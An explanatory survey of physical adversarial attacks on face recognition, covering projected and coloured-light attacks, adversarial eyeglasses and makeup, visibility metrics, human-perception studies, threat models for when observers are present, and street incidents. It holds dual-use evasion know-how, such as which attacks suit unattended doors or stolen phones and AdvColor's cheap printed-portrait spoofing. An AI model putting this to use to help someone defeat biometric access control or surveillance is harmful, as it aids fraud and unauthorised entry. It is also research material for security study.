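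The attack works best in a dim room, where an onlooker would see a projector aimed at someone's face and patches of coloured light on the skin. Nguyen and colleagues found that patterns on only part of the face, such as the cheeks or forehead, were more likely to succeed, because light over the whole face could stop the detector from finding it. A smaller pattern may also attract less attention, but standing at a door with a projector aimed at one's face would still be hard to explain innocently. The researchers suggest using a portable mini projector, which would be easier to hide, although the light on the face would still be visible.

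ProjAttacker, a later method summarised in *Face De-Identification*, models the process more closely. It fits the pattern to a three-dimensional model of the face, calculates how projected light mixes with skin colour and room light, and simulates the camera's image processing. Predicting more accurately how the pattern will appear on camera could let an attacker use a fainter one. The survey gives no success rates for the method and no evidence of how the projection looks to people nearby.

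Another method, VLA, tries to hide the projected pattern by rapidly alternating it with a second image that cancels it out. Fang and colleagues explain that when the images change more than 25 times a second, people see a blend of the two, but a camera can capture the pattern alone. They report a success rate above 85% against FaceNet on real faces. If the camera's exposure covers both images, it also blends them, which weakens the attack. Even when the pattern is invisible, bystanders may notice the projector or the light on the attacker's face.

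Relighting attacks change the lighting on a face without projecting a pattern. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers searched for lamp positions and brightnesses that cause a recognition model to make errors, then recreated them with a lamp on a robotic arm. The face looks naturally lit, though from an unusual direction. AdvColor takes a similar approach with coloured lighting.

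Cameras that record more than one band make most of these attacks harder. An infrared spot would not appear in a visible-light image, nor would a projected colour pattern appear in an infrared one, so a system that compares the two images can detect the mismatch, as some multi-sensor anti-spoofing checks do. Measuring the shape of the face does not necessarily prevent an attack. Some three-dimensional systems project a known pattern of light onto the face and calculate its shape from how the pattern bends. *Face De-Identification* describes an attack that alters this pattern or adds light to it, so that the system reconstructs the wrong shape even when the attacker moves her head.

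## Measuring whether people would notice, and what concealment costs

Researchers often call an attack natural without checking whether other people agree. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks of all kinds. Twenty claimed that their attack looked natural or would escape human notice, but 11 of those reported no experiment to support this, and only five tested it on people. Such tests are also rare in research on attacks against face recognition. The researchers who made the hats, stickers, makeup and infrared caps mostly judged their own designs, with the learned eyeglasses of Sharif and colleagues a rare exception.

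Without a measure of visibility, nobody can say how much attack strength a designer gives up by making a pattern look ordinary.

### The tradeoff as a formula

The attacker's problem can be written as a single sum to minimise:

$$\min_p \; L(p) + \lambda V(p).$$

Here $p$ is the pattern and $L(p)$ is the attack loss, which is low when the pattern fools the recognition model. $V(p)$ is a penalty for visibility, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. When $\lambda$ is zero, visibility has no effect on the search. As $\lambda$ rises, the search produces a less visible pattern but a weaker attack.

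Suppose Ana wants to dodge recognition and can choose from three eyeglass designs. The attack loss is her similarity score with her own record when she wears the glasses, and the visibility penalty is the share of onlookers who would find them odd. The numbers are made up.

| Design | Score with Ana's record | Onlookers who find it odd | Sum when λ = 0.2 | Sum when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright blotches | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
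| Muted tortoiseshell | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Neon stripes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.10 |

The tortoiseshell dominates the stripes, meaning it is stronger and less visible, so Ana should never pick the stripes. She should pick the blotches over the tortoiseshell when the weight $\lambda$ is below 0.4, and the tortoiseshell when it is above. Designs that no other design dominates make up the frontier. A researcher can trace it by running the search with many values of $\lambda$ and plotting the strength and visibility of each result.

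Moving along the frontier from the blotches to the tortoiseshell raises Ana's score by 0.20. At a match threshold of 0.45, both designs evade recognition and she loses only some safety margin, but at 0.35 the tortoiseshell no longer works.

Varying the weight can also miss useful designs. If the stripes scored 0.32 instead of 0.50, neither of the other designs would dominate them, but they still wouldn't have the lowest sum at any value of $\lambda$. Ana would find them only by setting a limit on visibility, such as 0.70, and looking for the strongest design within it.

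Results from different papers can't go on one frontier because each paper has its own versions of $L$ and $V$. For example, the recognition rates for the corridor makeup and the Luxembourg chevrons come from test conditions too different for the rates to share an axis. Visibility is even harder to compare, since one team measures colourfulness, another asks raters and a third relies on its own opinion. A fair frontier would require testing every design with the same wearers, recognition model, threshold and observers.

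### What similarity scores measure

Studies of image files usually measure visibility by computing a score that compares the altered picture with the original. The simplest scores are pixel norms. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and Kurakin and colleagues' 16-step limit applied to this norm. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it grows with both the strength and the area of a pattern. Neither norm depends on the shape the changes form.

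Structural similarity, or SSIM, takes some account of shape. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, give a formula that multiplies two fractions, one for brightness and one for pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{2 m_a m_b + c_1}{m_a^2 + m_b^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2k + c_2}{v_a + v_b + c_2}.$$

For pictures $a$ and $b$, each $m$ is a picture's average brightness and each $v$ is the variance of its brightness. The covariance $k$ measures how closely the light and dark areas of one picture follow those of the other. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical pictures score 1.

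If we ignore the constants in the SSIM formula, brightening every pixel by 10 in a patch of skin with an average brightness of 100 and a variance of 400 gives an SSIM of 0.995. Brightening a random half of the pixels by 10 and darkening the rest by 10 gives about 0.89, because the speckle raises the variance to 500 but leaves the covariance at 400. Both changes have the same pixel norms, even though the speckle is easier to see.

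Learned perceptual distance, usually LPIPS, measures how much a neural network's internal responses to the two pictures differ. LPIPS weights these responses to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Identical pictures score 0, and a higher score means less similarity, the reverse of SSIM.

All these scores measure how much a picture has changed, not whether people would notice something worn. For example, plain black glasses that change 6.5% of the pixels by 120 levels each give a root-mean-square change of about 31 over the whole picture. A speckle of 8 levels across the whole picture gives a change of only 8. By this measure, the glasses are nearly four times as visible as speckled skin, even though they would attract no attention. A small, strange sticker can also score well, because it changes very little of the picture.

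Comparing patterned glasses with plain ones doesn't solve the problem, because red frames differ a lot from black ones and can be just as ordinary. The scores also don't account for the place, the season or the person wearing the object.

### Gains in image files

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, apply the weighted sum to attacks on general image classifiers. They keep the usual limit of 16 steps per pixel value. Existing attacks push many values all the way to such a limit, which leaves visible coloured speckle. To discourage this, they minimise

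$$-J(\delta) + \lambda \|\delta\|_\infty,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $J$ is the classifier's loss, which the attacker wants to increase, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value.

The search keeps a list of corrections alongside the perturbation, with one entry for each pixel value. At each step, it changes the perturbation in the direction that strengthens the attack, minus the correction. It then updates the list so that the corrections oppose the perturbation where it is large. The search is called "primal-dual" because the perturbation is the primal variable and the list of corrections is the dual variable.

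Dai and colleagues added this step to seven existing attacks, which lowered LPIPS by an average of 17%. The success rate, averaged over eight classifiers, rose slightly for six of the attacks and fell by 0.44 percentage points for the seventh. For one common attack, LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198 while the success rate rose from 42.86% to 44.19%. The older versions were therefore not on the frontier, and some of their visible speckle did not help the attack. The learned eyeglasses also improved on the 2016 ones in both appearance and strength.

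When Dai and colleagues raised the weight on the penalty, visibility scores at first improved with almost no drop in the success rate, but beyond a certain point the attack weakened sharply. They also found that comparing attacks at the same pixel limit is misleading. At 16 steps, a basic attack called PGD looked cleaner than stronger ones but succeeded only 32% of the time. With limits small enough to lower their success rate to 32%, the stronger attacks scored better than PGD on visibility.

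In most of the tests, the largest change was 16 steps with or without the penalty, so the $L_\infty$ norm did not improve for pictures that scored clearly better on the other metrics.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of their metrics matches human perception, and they call studies with people the natural next step. They also leave open whether the gains would remain after printing and photography. The particular gain they found may not help with eyeglass frames, because a designer can recolour the frames freely, so there is no tight limit at which pixel changes would cluster.

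Nafi and colleagues minimise a similar sum, with the model's confidence in the correct label as the attack loss and one minus SSIM as the penalty. Against one classifier trained to resist attacks, their method succeeded 99.77% of the time with an SSIM of 0.944, while an earlier method, AdvAD, succeeded 79.14% of the time with an SSIM of 0.832. The higher SSIM is less impressive because their method optimises for it, though LPIPS also improved on average.

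Attacks on hardened models seem harder to conceal. Nafi and colleagues report that attacks designed for good perceptual scores often succeed less against these models, and *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on robust networks. Sharif and colleagues wrote in 2019 that defensive training increases the perturbation an attacker needs, but that it was unclear whether people would notice the increase.

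### Asking people about altered pictures

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, showed 127 people original and altered pictures of animals. Participants rated each picture from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered). All four attacks had the same limit on changes to pixel values, about 13 steps out of 255. The table gives the share of ratings that were 0 or 1, and the share of altered pictures that kept most of their effect after JPEG compression.

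| Attack | Rated unaltered or only slightly visible | Kept most of their effect after compression |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82.34% | 4.67% |
| ECLIPSE | 62.55% | 89.33% |
| SimBA | 27.23% | 4.00% |
| Square Attack | 8.94% | 26.67% |

Under the same pixel limit, one attack was hard to see and another was obvious, so the $L_\infty$ norm doesn't measure what people notice. ECLIPSE, which Panebianco and colleagues designed, appears to outperform SimBA and the Square Attack on both visibility and surviving compression. SimBA-DCT is less visible than ECLIPSE but rarely survives compression. However, the compression test allowed perturbations twice as strong as those people rated, so the visibility and compression results come from different images.

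Testing ECLIPSE with and without its smoothing step gives a cleaner measure of how much concealment weakens an attack. Smoothing the estimated changes before applying them makes the pattern coarser. With this step, 89.33% of the altered pictures kept most of their effect after compression, compared with only 24% without it. But more than half of the participants found the smoothed version more visible. The same conflict between durability and concealment makes patterns coarser when they have to survive a camera.

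Panebianco and colleagues used only image files and leave printed examples to future work, although the study's subtitle refers to the real world.

A larger study, *Hide and Seek* (2022), compared 20 attacks using 24 image metrics and more than 1,500 survey responses. Most of the attacks made changes that people could see. Some metrics were useful, but a significant gap remained between the metrics and what people noticed.

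People can also overlook very large changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested two attacks, one that changed colours and one that changed textures, with no limit on how much any pixel could change. In the study, 598 online workers saw pairs of pictures for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for the other, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. A plausible colour change can be very large when measured pixel by pixel and still look normal, as can a different pair of glasses.

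### Painted cars and a disputed claim of naturalness

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan et al., 2020), which is unrelated to the Luxembourg face-paint study of the same name, presents AdvCam, an attack that makes large changes but gives them a natural-looking style. In a study with 130 people, participants judged AdvCam's pictures natural and realistic 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for an attack limited to changing each pixel by at most 16 steps and 19.0% for an undisguised adversarial patch. These percentages cover only altered pictures, so they don't show how far AdvCam falls short of an ordinary photograph.

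Li and colleagues later included unaltered pictures in a test of AdvCam and four other attacks on cars. They rendered 2,688 pictures in a driving simulator, varying the distance, angle, background and lighting. The 126 participants, recruited on a campus, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack, which was not AdvCam, averaged 2.77.

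The two studies addressed different questions about different objects, so they don't directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues also had to recreate AdvCam's design using a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu, which may have looked odd on a car. Replacing it with a picture of a cat raised the rating by about 6%, far too little to close the gap. Because Li and colleagues included an ordinary car for comparison, their result is the better guide to whether an attack looks ordinary.

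Viewing conditions mattered more than the choice of picture. Changing the conditions alone raised naturalness ratings by up to 34.73%, and cars looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. The conditions also changed how the attacks ranked. The UPC attack looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from certain angles. Researchers who rate glasses in only one photograph could therefore pick the wrong design for a camera at the end of a corridor.

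Li and colleagues also checked the image metrics against their ratings, using a correlation that equals 1 when a metric ranks pictures exactly as people do. SSIM reached 0.46 and LPIPS only 0.11. On another 504 photographs of real scenes, SSIM fell to 0.36 and the correlation for LPIPS changed sign. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial patterns may corrupt the features such metrics rely on, which is plausible for LPIPS because it is based on a neural network. They advise against using either metric to judge how natural a physical attack looks. A network they trained on the ratings reached 0.75 in the simulator but only 0.43 on the real photographs, so it can't replace human raters yet.

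People may be more sensitive to something odd on a face than on a car. The study gives reason to be cautious about image metrics and single photographs, but its scores don't apply to eyeglasses or makeup.

### The eyeglass rating study

The best evidence on a wearable face attack comes from a 2019 online study by Sharif and colleagues. The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States, aged 18 to 73, and said they were developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 real and 15 attack designs in random order and labelled each one as real or algorithmically generated. All the glasses had the same shape, so only the colouring differed.

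| Designs | Marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real glasses | 61% |
| All learned attack designs | 47% |
| Learned, for attacks on image files | 49% |
| Learned, for physical attacks | 45% |
| 2016 method, for attacks on image files | 31% |
| 2016 method, for physical attacks | 34% |
| Solid frames with only slight changes to each pixel | 30% |

Participants called 39% of the real glasses fake, so the useful comparison is between the rates for real and attack glasses. Sharif and colleagues decided in advance to count attack glasses as inconspicuous if participants marked them as real about as often as real glasses, with no statistically significant difference. As a group, the learned designs failed this test. Participants marked them as real 47% of the time, significantly less than the 61% for real glasses. The learned designs still did much better than the older ones. Limiting the change to each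 pixel didn't help, which is more evidence against pixel norms.

The most convincing 26% of the learned glasses designs for attacks on image files looked as real, on average, as the most convincing half of the real glasses. For physical attacks, the top 14% reached a similar level. These figures may matter more to an attacker than the average across all designs, because she needs only one convincing pair. They probably overstate somewhat how real the best designs looked, because picking designs by their ratings also picks those that happened to get generous raters.

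Participants were less likely to mark glasses as real when they were designed for harder attacks. They marked 52% of the designs for individual dodging as real, but only 38% of those for universal dodging, which have to work for many wearers. Sharif and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.80 for this difference. Participants marked 43% of the designs that also had to fool attack-detection software as real, compared with 49% of those that did not. The difference between digital designs (49%) and physical ones (45%) could be due to chance.

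These differences are the most direct measurement of how much strengthening an attack worsens its appearance, because the same people rated designs made by the same method. They don't cover the full tradeoff between strength and appearance, because the study didn't have people rate designs made with different weights on realism.

Participants judged flat, unshaded drawings of the designs, with no one wearing them. They also knew that some designs came from an algorithm, and asking whether a design is generated or real doesn't measure whether its wearer looks suspicious. People may not care that a shopper's frames look computer-designed, and a believable pattern may still look strange on a bank customer in a suit.

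### Realistic masks and people who weren't warned

Psychologists have used hyper-realistic masks, which are made of hand-painted silicone and cover the head and neck, to test whether unwarned observers notice something false on a face. The masks aren't adversarial examples, because they aren't computed to fool a recognition model.

Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, seated a man on a bench at a university in Britain or Japan. Each passer-by saw him in a realistic mask, an obvious party mask or no mask. The researchers stopped passers-by 5 or 20 metres away from him and asked them to rate his trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness. The passers-by then turned away and answered increasingly direct questions about him.

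*Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) tested people at closer range. At the London Science Museum, 54 visitors acted as passport officers for a masked traveller 2 metres away, who stayed in view while they answered. The table gives the share who reported a mask or, in the museum study's second question, a disguise.

| What people saw | Without a hint | After a general hint | When asked directly about a mask |
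|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face on the bench | 0% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Realistic mask on the bench | 1.3% | 3.1% | 42.5% |
| Party mask on the bench | 42% to 49% | 67% to 82% | 96.5% |
| Realistic mask at the passport desk | 13% | 22% | 90% |

Only two of the 160 people who saw the realistic mask on the bench mentioned it unprompted. A hint brought the total to five, all of whom had stood 5 metres away. But the open question missed many people who had noticed a mask. More than half of those who saw the party mask didn't mention it either, although nearly all of them recognised it as a mask when asked directly. Some people who saw the realistic mask may also have had doubts they didn't mention.

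At the passport desk, telling visitors about mask fraud raised the share who reported a mask to 90%. Suggestion may explain part of this increase. Every visitor saw the masked man, so the study didn't measure how many would have wrongly reported a mask on a bare-faced man. On the bench, 8.6% of people made that mistake.

Even people who know what to look for make mistakes. In *More human than human* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2019), participants tried to tell photographs of masks from photographs of real faces. They were wrong 33% of the time after a half-second look and 20% of the time with no time limit. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

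These results suggest that the eyeglass raters, who were looking for fakes, may have noticed more than passers-by would. The people at the bench also paid more attention than passers-by, since someone had asked them to judge the man's face. But a silicone mask looks like a face, which is what people expect to see, whereas eyeglass frames with bright blotches may be more like the party mask, which people rarely missed when asked.

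People can also notice things in person that they would miss in a picture. In 2017, Sanders and colleagues showed photographs of the masks to another 120 people, and none of them mentioned a mask without being asked directly, whereas five of the 82 people who saw one live at 5 metres did. They also observed informally that silicone dulls smiles and frowns and probably affects speech, but they didn't test whether this gives the wearer away. An adversarial sticker could also give the wearer away if the paper stays flat when she raises her eyebrows, or if its edge catches the light as she turns. Adversarial glasses should be less likely to do so, since ordinary frames are rigid too. The eyeglass study used flat drawings, so it could not test for any of these effects.

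None of the mask studies used a pattern designed to fool software. Researchers could adapt the bench experiment by having the same person wear plain glasses, learned adversarial glasses and the garish 2016 pair in front of different passers-by. The plain glasses would show how often people report something odd when nothing is wrong, and the garish pair would show how often people fail to mention something obvious.

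An attacker also has to get past more than one person. If each person who comes within 2 metres has a 13% chance of noticing, independently of the others, there is a 75% chance that at least one of ten people will notice. People in a queue probably look less carefully than visitors acting as passport officers, so the real figure may be much lower, but the risk still grows with each person who gets a close look.

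## Where a human observer matters and where none is present

Visibility limits an attack only if someone is watching, or will watch later, and can intervene. At some cameras, nobody sees the attacker up close. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone at home can wear neon stripes or a paper mask, because only the phone can reject her.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made a related complaint about research on defences. They found that well over fifty papers assumed an attacker who receives an image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where attackers would need to make their changes undetectable, but found no convincing example.

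### Five limits on an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to show the system.

| Constraint | What the attacker may present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that people can't tell | None that they found convincing |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
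| Non-suspicious input | Anything that people would take for a real input | A disguise worn past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A stolen phone |

Preserving content still allows obvious changes. People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture if they can follow the fight.

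A disguise is only loosely a perturbation of Ana's face. The term implies a starting point, and a guard who has never met her has no undisguised face to compare with the disguise, so it doesn't matter how far it departs from her usual appearance. She can look like anybody, provided he doesn't realise she is wearing a disguise.

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with a site that bans certain people. Cameras search for the banned faces, while guards who don't know those faces check that everybody's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. A banned group that wants to get any one member inside can choose whom to send, and that member can wear any disguise that looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, that member could wear anything that fooled the cameras.

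The argument doesn't cover every observer. A receptionist who greets Ana each morning knows what she normally looks like and would notice a new sticker on her forehead. A guard may also have a picture of the person she claims to be. Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection to the eyeglass attack of Sharif and colleagues. They note that a guard at a checkpoint that admits only listed people could compare the attacker with the picture the system returns. They think the attacker would therefore prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which could also fool the guard, to glasses that fool only the software.

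The paper presents its scenarios as sketches and doesn't claim a full understanding of each threat. It also acknowledges that a subtler attack has advantages even where subtlety isn't required, because the attacker can deny it more easily and may be able to use it longer before anyone detects it.

How much attack strength an attacker should give up to look ordinary depends on how often someone is watching. In a made-up example, an attacker can choose between bright glasses that fool the software 90% of the time and plain ones that fool it 50% of the time. A guard who gets a close look stops the attacker 60% of the time in the bright pair and 10% of the time in the plain pair.

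| | Nobody looks | A guard always looks closely |
|---|---|---|
| Bright glasses | 90% get through | 36% get through |
| Plain glasses | 50% get through | 45% get through |

The plain pair is the better choice only if a guard looks closely in more than about 82% of attempts. This figure assumes that being stopped by a guard is no worse than being rejected by the software. If the guard would call the police, whereas a rejected visitor can walk away, the plain pair becomes the better choice at a lower percentage. If nobody watches the camera, the attacker has no reason to consider visibility when designing the pattern, unless she expects someone to review the pictures later.

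### Who could notice, and when

The next table gives typical arrangements for five kinds of system. Individual sites differ.

| Setting | Who could notice at the time | Who could notice later |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed border gate | Officers and other travellers | Investigators, if the gate stores images |
| Street surveillance | Officers near the camera and passers-by | Anyone who reviews other footage of the street |
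| Unstaffed door | Somebody who happens to walk past | Security staff, if the door stores images |
| Stolen phone | Nobody, if the thief is alone | Probably nobody |
| Remote identity check | Staff, if they watch the video live | Fraud investigators, if the service keeps the video |

At a staffed border gate, fooling the software may not be enough. If Ana travels on Boris's passport, an officer who opens it sees his photograph and her face, and a pattern designed to change how the software encodes her face doesn't make her look like him. Dodging, or avoiding a match, doesn't help her much either, because a traveller who fails to match her passport doesn't get through and will probably be sent to an officer. If the border agency also searches a watchlist, a pattern that lowers her score against her watchlist record will tend to lower her score against her own passport photograph too.

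Street surveillance is more favourable to dodging. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes a police operation in Victoria, central London, in May 2026. Software compared passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people and alerted an officer in a van to possible matches. Officers on the pavement then stopped the person flagged. According to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026), trained officers review each alert before anyone acts on it. Someone who dodges recognition triggers no alert, so nobody has a reason to compare her face with a photograph. She only has to avoid looking odd to the officers and pedestrians around her.

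Police are unlikely to discover her by reviewing the system later, because within seconds it deletes the data of anyone who doesn't match. Other cameras in the street may still have recorded her. Police statistics wouldn't show that she had evaded the system either. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on live facial recognition, told reporters that scans of more than 3 million faces in a year had produced 10 false alerts. That figure counts people the software wrongly matched, not wanted people it missed.

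In August 2026, Greater Manchester Police used the same technology at the city's Caribbean Carnival, where a painted face would probably attract less attention than in Victoria on a Monday.

404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* reports that police also use face recognition in traffic stops and immigration raids, with tools that can identify almost anyone from a phone camera. An officer holding the phone stands close enough to see the edge of a sticker and can ask the person to take it off.

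At an unstaffed door, an attacker can hold up a photograph or set up a projector as long as nobody walks past, and she can try repeatedly if the door allows it. Stored pictures may later show exactly what she did, which would end her plausible deniability, but by then she has already been inside. Staff may never look at the pictures unless something prompts them to, such as a theft or a complaint from the person she impersonated that he wasn't there that day.

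Later human review is enough to make some attacks pointless. Gilmer and colleagues discuss number plates designed to make a traffic camera misread them. People can review the photographs, and a driver wrongly fined can contest the fine in court, so a misreading mainly guarantees that somebody will look at the picture. Gilmer and colleagues expect drivers to prefer methods that also defeat a human reviewer. A door with a biometric lock is different because the attacker gets in before the review begins.

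The thief with the stolen phone has the most freedom. She still has to make a physical object that works on the phone's sensors, which may measure depth as well as brightness, and the phone may lock after a few failures. Gilmer and colleagues cite a press report of hackers who said they had broken the iPhone X's face recognition. But if she uses her disguise to approve a payment in a shop, the cashier can see it.

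In a remote identity check, the attacker can choose the lighting, fix the camera in place and keep any equipment out of the picture. The reviewer sees only what the attacker's camera sends, so a paper edge that would be obvious across a table may not show. But the reviewer may be able to replay the video and compare the attacker with the photograph on her identity document. The fraudster with the fake driving licences used wigs, which have no computed pattern and look ordinary on camera.

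How much other people can see during a fingerprint or iris scan depends partly on where the sensor is. Pressing a finger against a reader hides the fingertip, so a bystander can't see anything stuck to it during the scan, although an officer could ask to inspect the hand beforehand. An iris reader examines a small area that people standing a metre away can't see in detail, so they might miss a patterned contact lens but would notice a patterned forehead. A face camera, by contrast, records what everyone in front of the person can also see.

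### Coloured light on a printed portrait

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers care too much about keeping attacks hidden. It claims, without giving figures, that most real-world access control systems are unattended, and that a cheap, easy attack can be more dangerous there than a subtle one.

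In the AdvColor attack, the attacker makes no attempt at concealment. She shows the camera a printed portrait of the person she wants to impersonate and shines coloured light on it, in plain view of anyone nearby. The print is easily matched to the target because it shows the target's face, but anti-spoofing software should reject a photograph. The coloured light is meant to make that software accept the print as a live person.

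Cao and colleagues tested this on a pipeline they had assembled from an anti-spoofing model, an image-quality check and a face-matching model. They photographed the prints with a phone on a tripod and passed the photographs to the software. Under ordinary light, the anti-spoofing model accepted 7% of the prints. In the best arrangement of lamp and camera, coloured light raised this to 96%, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time overall. The lamp and tripod together cost less than $38.

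The 88% is an upper figure. When the researchers used the same few colours for every portrait instead of finding one for each, overall success ranged from 24% to 87%, depending on the colour and the angles. Their written definition of the rate also includes only photographs that had passed the first two checks. If they calculated it that way, at most about 84% of all attempts succeeded.

Finding a suitable colour took an average of 24,315 queries per portrait in simulation, more than anyone could make at a real door. An attacker could run the search on a substitute model instead, but the resulting colour might not fool the real system. In tests on image files, the best fixed colour from one model fooled a second model on 31.6% of printed and replayed faces, and another colour fooled it on 10.5%.

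Commercial products did much better. Cao and colleagues took 500 photographs under randomly chosen colours, angles and distances and submitted them to two companies' anti-spoofing services. One accepted 10.6% and the other 3.2%. The researchers explain that the services required the area around the face to be in the picture, which exposed the edge of the paper. One service was also so sensitive to lighting that it often rejected the picture before its anti-spoofing model examined it.

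Limited access kept the researchers from searching for an effective colour, so these low rates don't show that the products would resist a carefully chosen one. The rates also don't show that coloured light helped, because the paper gives no commercial results for the same prints under white light, and the researchers' own model accepted 7% of prints without any attack. The commercial test didn't include face matching, so its rates aren't comparable with the 88%.

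Even a low success rate could matter at an unattended door. If each attempt had an independent 10.6% chance of passing the anti-spoofing check, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts would be 67%. At 3.2% per attempt, it would be 28%. However, repeated attempts with the same portrait would probably fail for the same reason, so the real gain from retrying is likely to be smaller. A limit on failed attempts would reduce it further.

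Cao and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could leave a coloured lamp near a door and reuse it. Even if the door had no guard, every employee who used it would see the lamp, and somebody would eventually ask why it was there.

### What industry workers said

Cao and colleagues then asked people who worked in industry which attacks worried them. They say they recruited 40 participants, but their participant table adds up to 50, and the published percentages fit only 50. For example, 78% of 40 isn't a whole number.

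In the survey, 78% of participants judged unrestricted attacks, which have no tight limit on how much they change the picture, more harmful in practice than restricted ones, and 98% judged them easier to carry out. Participants rated AdvColor both the most visible attack and the most harmful.

The sample is weak evidence about the industry. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $20 each. Some participants said they worked in fields such as self-driving cars and virtual reality. The researchers also supplied the examples, descriptions and success rates of the attacks, including their own, AdvColor. Presenting it as cheap and highly successful may have encouraged participants to rank it first.

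The survey also can't separate the effect of visibility from that of cost and difficulty. Most of the visible attacks were simple, while the hidden ones needed more computation and expertise. All the participants agreed that the cost of equipment mattered when judging a threat, so they may have rated AdvColor highly because anyone can buy a lamp. They might have been even more worried about an equally cheap attack that nobody could see. More than half, including all the managers, also said that the harm from restricted attacks should not be underestimated.

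The results do support the narrower claim that being garish doesn't make an attack less effective where no one is watching. A defender who prepares only for subtle attacks may miss a garish one. A guard at the door would stop an AdvColor attack even if it fooled the software.

### Wearing the paint in public

A few people have described wearing anti-recognition makeup in public. The journalist Robinson Meyer wore CV Dazzle, bold makeup meant to defeat older face detectors, around Washington for several days. In *Anti-Surveillance Camouflage for Your Face* (Meyer, 2014), he reports that people stared at him on escalators, on pavements and in restaurants. When he was with friends who looked normal, strangers seemed to assume that he was on his way to a show or playing a joke, but when he was alone in a market, he had to explain himself to two women who asked about the paint. He also worried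 that if he fell ill in the street, strangers might take it for an act and not help.

In *Under Cover*, Malle (2020) describes a similar walk through Midtown Manhattan at lunchtime. Groups of office workers turned to look and laughed, and a mother and daughter hurried away from her.

She also spoke to an organiser of the Dazzle Club, which held monthly walks in London with painted faces. On the first walk, in King's Cross, near an art and design college, bystanders eagerly asked whether the group was part of a fashion shoot. The next month, in the Canary Wharf business district, security guards followed the group and pedestrians moved away nervously. Reactions to the same kind of makeup therefore differed between the two districts. Both walks were in a group, which is easier to notice than one person.

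On 9 February 2020, Moscow police detained members of an activist group who had painted their faces. The arrests came minutes into their march, according to The Moscow Times' *Activists Protest Facial Recognition in Moscow* (2020). RFE/RL's *Russian Anti-Surveillance Activists Detained At Moscow Protest* places the group outside the presidential administration, protesting against government surveillance, so police may well have detained them for the protest rather than the paint.

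These accounts show that bold makeup can draw attention, but they don't measure how often. Journalists who wear strange makeup for an article are looking for reactions, and people who saw it but thought nothing of it don't appear in the story. Most of the wearers also wanted others to notice. Dazed's *How effective is anti-face make-up to evade AI surveillance* reports renewed interest in dazzle makeup among protesters and young people on TikTok, who use it partly to make a public point about surveillance. None of this shows how people would react to the learned eyeglasses or the light corridor makeup, which designers meant to look ordinary.

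### Covering the face

A scarf pulled over the nose removes information from the picture, whereas an adversarial pattern adds misleading information. Wearing a scarf requires no knowledge of the recognition model, but everyone can see that the wearer has hidden part of her face. A pattern can leave most of the face visible, so a guard who knows the wearer can still recognise her and a witness can still describe her.

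In the best-known British incident, a man in a baseball cap pulled up his fleece to hide the lower half of his face while the Metropolitan Police were testing face recognition in Romford, London, in 2019. Officers stopped him because they believed he was acting suspiciously, The Register (2019) reported. The force had said beforehand that it would not necessarily treat people who declined a scan as suspicious, but witnesses said officers stopped several people who covered their faces or pulled up their hoods, according to The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera*.

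Police fined the man £90 for disorderly behaviour, not for hiding his face. They said he had become aggressive and threatened officers after they stopped him (Thompson, 2019, *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial*). Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who was monitoring the trial, said there was nothing suspicious about him and that he had a right to avoid the cameras.

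His timing probably mattered as much as the fleece. Carlo's group said that he pulled up his top and lowered his head after seeing signs about the cameras, so anyone watching could see his face before and after he covered it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, a guard normally can't make that comparison. A man who arrived on a cold day with a scarf already over his chin might have walked past without trouble. An attacker who puts on her glasses in front of the camera makes the same mistake of showing her face first.

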